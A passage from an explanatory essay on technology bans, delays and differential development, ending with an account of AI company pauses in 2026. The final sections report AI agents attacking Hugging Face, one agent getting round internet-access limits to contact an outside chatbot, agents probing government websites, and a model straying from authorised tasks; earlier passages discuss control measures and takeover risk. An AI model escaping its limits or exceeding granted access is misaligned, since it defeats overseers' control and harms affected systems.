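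Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without giving it perfect goals. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, keep records and install automatic cut-offs, and defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative AI risk. They decline to give it a probability because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate one.

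This is a strong reply to stories in which a laboratory switches on a single machine and it takes over the world overnight. It is weaker if competition pushes companies to give AI power before they have tested it properly. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that AI agents can gain access that nobody meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success against professional canvassers makes this prediction less convincing, but doesn't refute it, since giving to charity may be what a donor wants.

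Much of the disagreement is about whether people can learn to control strong AI systems from failures in weak ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems to appear early, while they are still small enough to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive problem to appear only when a system is too powerful to correct, so a long series of earlier repairs would be falsely reassuring. Both sides expect developers to be able to correct today's systems, so experience with those systems cannot settle the disagreement.

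Someone who is unsure can give weight to both arguments. A person who is 90 per cent confident that Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if they are wrong, should put the risk at about 10 per cent. On Jones's figures with $\gamma$ at 2, that risk is too high to accept for infinite consumption alone, but not if AI would also double life expectancy.

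## What follows for a technology that is judged net-negative?

Whether to ban a technology or speed it up depends on what the available policies would do, not only on whether the technology is net-negative. That judgment compares a world that has the technology with one that never had it, and governments cannot choose between those worlds. They can choose a tax, a delay, a limit on certain uses or a ban, each with its own drawbacks and chance of working. Suppose a technology does 100 units more harm than good each year. If a ban stopped only a fifth of its use and enforcing it did 30 units of harm a year, the ban would make things worse unless that fifth accounted for at least 30 of the 100 units.

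How quickly to introduce a technology is a separate choice. A hypothetical technology might be worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and nobody could withdraw it after launch. A year of tests would reveal which it is, but the delay would cut the benefit from 10 to 9.

| Chance that it is dangerous | Launch now | Ban for ever | Test for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 7.2 |
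| 30% | −2 | 0 | 6.3 |

Launching immediately is net-positive at a 20 per cent chance of danger and net-negative at 30 per cent, but testing first is the best policy in both cases. This assumes that the tests are reliable and that everyone waits for the results.

### Will someone build it anyway?

Many people doubt that anyone can stop a useful technology for long. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states a strong version of this view, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Funding and politics affect which capabilities come first, but as instruments and general knowledge improve, even a neglected capability takes only a tiny effort to reach. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*,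 gives the example of the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991.

Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture must be true. Some capability might be impossible to reach, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. He also notes that having a capability does not mean using it. More importantly for policy, the conjecture sets no timeline. It would hold whether a dangerous capability arrived in 2030 or 2300, but the difference would matter a great deal to the people alive in between.

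The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which people passed up a valuable technology because of harms that would fall mainly on others, and its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) covers nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all four of its nuclear power stations by 1990. In 2011, after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. The United States never banned reactors, but those begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. France, by contrast, expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors.

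AI Impacts estimates that American regulation of nuclear power costs the country tens of billions of dollars and causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year. This probably overstates the role of regulation, since demand for electricity was also slowing. It probably overstates the deaths too, because the higher figure assumes that reactors would replace coal at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, while Henneman and colleagues' figures imply a far lower rate for American coal plants by 2020.

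*Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists two other cases that AI Impacts has investigated. One is geoengineering, which AI Impacts thinks could be worth trillions of dollars a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even the experiments that would have to come first. The other is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but researchers ran the first one for Covid-19 only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

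These cases don't refute the completion conjecture, because engineers developed nuclear power long before Italians rejected it, and someone may yet use geoengineering. But they do undermine the common claim that valuable technologies can't be stopped, since whole countries have gone without one for decades.

Past cases of restraint are weaker evidence about technologies that would make their developers rich. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mainly questions whether anyone was really tempted to develop the technologies in question. Most of the benefit of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine goes to the public, so a company loses little by not pursuing it. An AI developer can keep much more of the value it creates. The taboo on geoengineering research was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject grew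 more than twentyfold in two years.

### When bans hold

Sandberg surveyed attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found none that was completely effective. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry wanted it to. In the 1990s the American government tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading, but computer code crossed borders too easily. Drug laws have failed to end the production or use of recreational drugs, though they have greatly reduced scientific research on them.

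Other bans have held fairly well. In 1995 governments agreed not to use laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks these bans worked simply because very few people want to clone themselves.

Sandberg concludes from such examples that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many developers, customers or regulators are involved. He chose the examples himself, so these are rules of thumb, but they fit the withdrawal of leaded petrol and CFCs, which few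 companies made and which had available substitutes.

A single authority matters partly because of what Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

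even though every one of them means well.

| Condition | Fossil fuels | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, visible infrastructure | Yes for power stations, no for cars and stoves | Yes | Yes for training the largest models, no for running copies of small ones |
| Weak demand | No | Often, where other sources of electricity are cheaper | No |
| One point of decision | No | Usually, within one country | No, but only a few companies and governments matter most |

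A general ban on fossil fuels meets none of the three conditions, but a ban on new coal-fired power stations has a much better chance where something cleaner can replace them. Reactors are the easiest of the three technologies to ban, so a country's ban on them is poor evidence that they do more harm than good.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, is harder to judge. Training one takes a lot of equipment, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. A partly successful ban might also be worth less for AI than for nuclear power. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so stopping half of them removes about half the waste. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban as leaky as those in Sandberg's survey would not be enough.

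*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues, more hopefully, that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Innovation takes capital, educated people and the rule of law, and countries that flout international rules seldom attract innovation. Copying an existing technology is far easier. A ban on a more dangerous kind of AI would therefore be most likely to work before anyone had built it. One reader replied that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find AI harder to regulate than nuclear power.

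### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Even if people will eventually develop a dangerous technology, they may be able to develop protection against it first. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it or replace it.

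The locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s are a safety technology. They leave the bomb as destructive as before, but a thief or a rogue officer without the right code cannot arm it. Sandberg adds that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Safety features added late often work badly, which is a reason to develop them before a technology is in use.

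New encryption methods are a defence against quantum computers, which could one day break nearly all the codes that now protect messages and bank accounts. The new methods have to be in use well before then, because spies can store messages now and read them later. If replacing the old codes takes ten years, and some secrets must last another ten, the work has to start 20 years before such a computer exists.

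Solar power is a substitute for coal. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

of its original price. Governments that paid for expensive panels early on therefore helped to make later ones cheap, and nobody had to ban coal first. According to an earlier version of *Differential technology development*, the approach can be useful even when a harmful technology is already widespread, as coal was.

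The approach is also politically easier, because researchers resist cuts to their funding but welcome new grants. The mechanism behind the unilateralist's curse now works in society's favour, since a useful safety project that nine funders wrongly reject will still go ahead if a tenth pays for it.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will reduce risk. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it in designing a stealth bomber. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together.

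Sandberg accepts that prediction often fails but thinks some cases are fairly clear. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI. Sandberg still thinks it is clear that methods of making AI safe should come before very powerful systems. But Nielsen warns that a perfectly obedient AI could do enormous damage serving a dictator or a doomsday cult. A method that makes AI obey its user would reduce the risk of losing control of it but could increase the risk of misuse.

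### Learning before it is too late

Evgeny Morozov quotes David Collingridge's summary of the Collingridge dilemma in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology is hard to control later because groups with an interest in keeping it have grown up around it.

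The dilemma is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Physicians warned about leaded petrol while it was new, and governments phased out CFCs after a large industry had come to rely on them. Testing a technology early or keeping it easy to withdraw can also make the dilemma less severe. In the example at the start of this section, suppose people could withdraw a dangerous version after a loss of 1 instead of 30. With a 30 per cent chance of danger, launching at once would be worth 6.7, slightly more than waiting for the tests. Waiting is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible.

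Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly a society should adopt a technology that could spread through the whole economy but might cause a disaster. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a disaster will eventually come and $\lambda$ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. If it happens, each sector that has adopted the technology has a chance $\eta$ of being unable to switch back. In their numerical example, a sector should adopt when

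$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology ($Q_N$) rather than the old one ($Q_O$). The bracket is the present value of what a trapped sector would lose. It depends on the growth rates of the two technologies, $g_N$ and $g_O$, the discount rate $\rho$, and the yearly damage $\delta$, measured as a multiple of the new technology's output.

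Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be trapped, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. With these numbers, the formula gives the following path if no disaster happens.

| Years elapsed | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors adopting, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting, if it grows 3.8% a year |
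|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The better technology takes longer to spread through the whole economy, almost 60 years instead of just over 40. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if it will keep growing quickly, the gains lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come.

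Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too soon because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. High-risk sectors may also adopt it before low-risk ones. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors. Where governments cannot set such taxes, they suggest a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk sectors wait.

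The 60-year figure depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. If people learn mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that small early experiments may be worthwhile. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

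### The costs of waiting

Delaying a technology is useful only if people learn more about it in the meantime. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing partly because those opponents have resisted the research. Similarly, because countries built fewer nuclear reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer.

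Delay can also cause deaths, as it probably did with Covid-19 vaccines. Bostrom's model of when to launch advanced AI counts the people who would die of other causes before the launch. Regulators have little reason to count such deaths, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage inventors. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability law became possible.

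A further worry is that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will take the lead. Suppose that a careful company is sure to build a powerful AI first, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a year's pause would cut this to 3 per cent. Suppose too that its rival's system would carry a 20 per cent risk. If $p$ is the chance that the rival overtakes during the pause, the total risk is

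$$(1-p)\times 3\% + p\times 20\%$$

The pause is worthwhile only if $p$ is below about 12 per cent. If the rival's risk were 7 per cent, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the two sides disagree about how much more dangerous the rival is and how easily it could catch up.

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks people accept the worry about rivals too readily. Some people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity respond by trying to build a safer one first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that trying to prevent such machines from being built is at least worth considering. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, also rejects the comparison with an ordinary arms race, which one side can win by pulling ahead, because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In that case,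 being first helps little unless the leader is much safer.

### The pauses of 2026

Some AI companies slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

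OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping most work in which its most capable models used tools. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so because an agent got round limits on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

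Industry leaders drew different conclusions from these months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

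The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop its own work when it finds a fault, even at some commercial cost. Sandberg's conditions are easy to meet inside one company, since the managers control the computers and can make a single decision. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a whole industry could stop. Each was temporary or limited to certain work, and most came after something had gone wrong. Rivals also kept going, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first.

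On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. An enforceable limit on the largest training runs would probably need both governments, and by early October neither had announced one.
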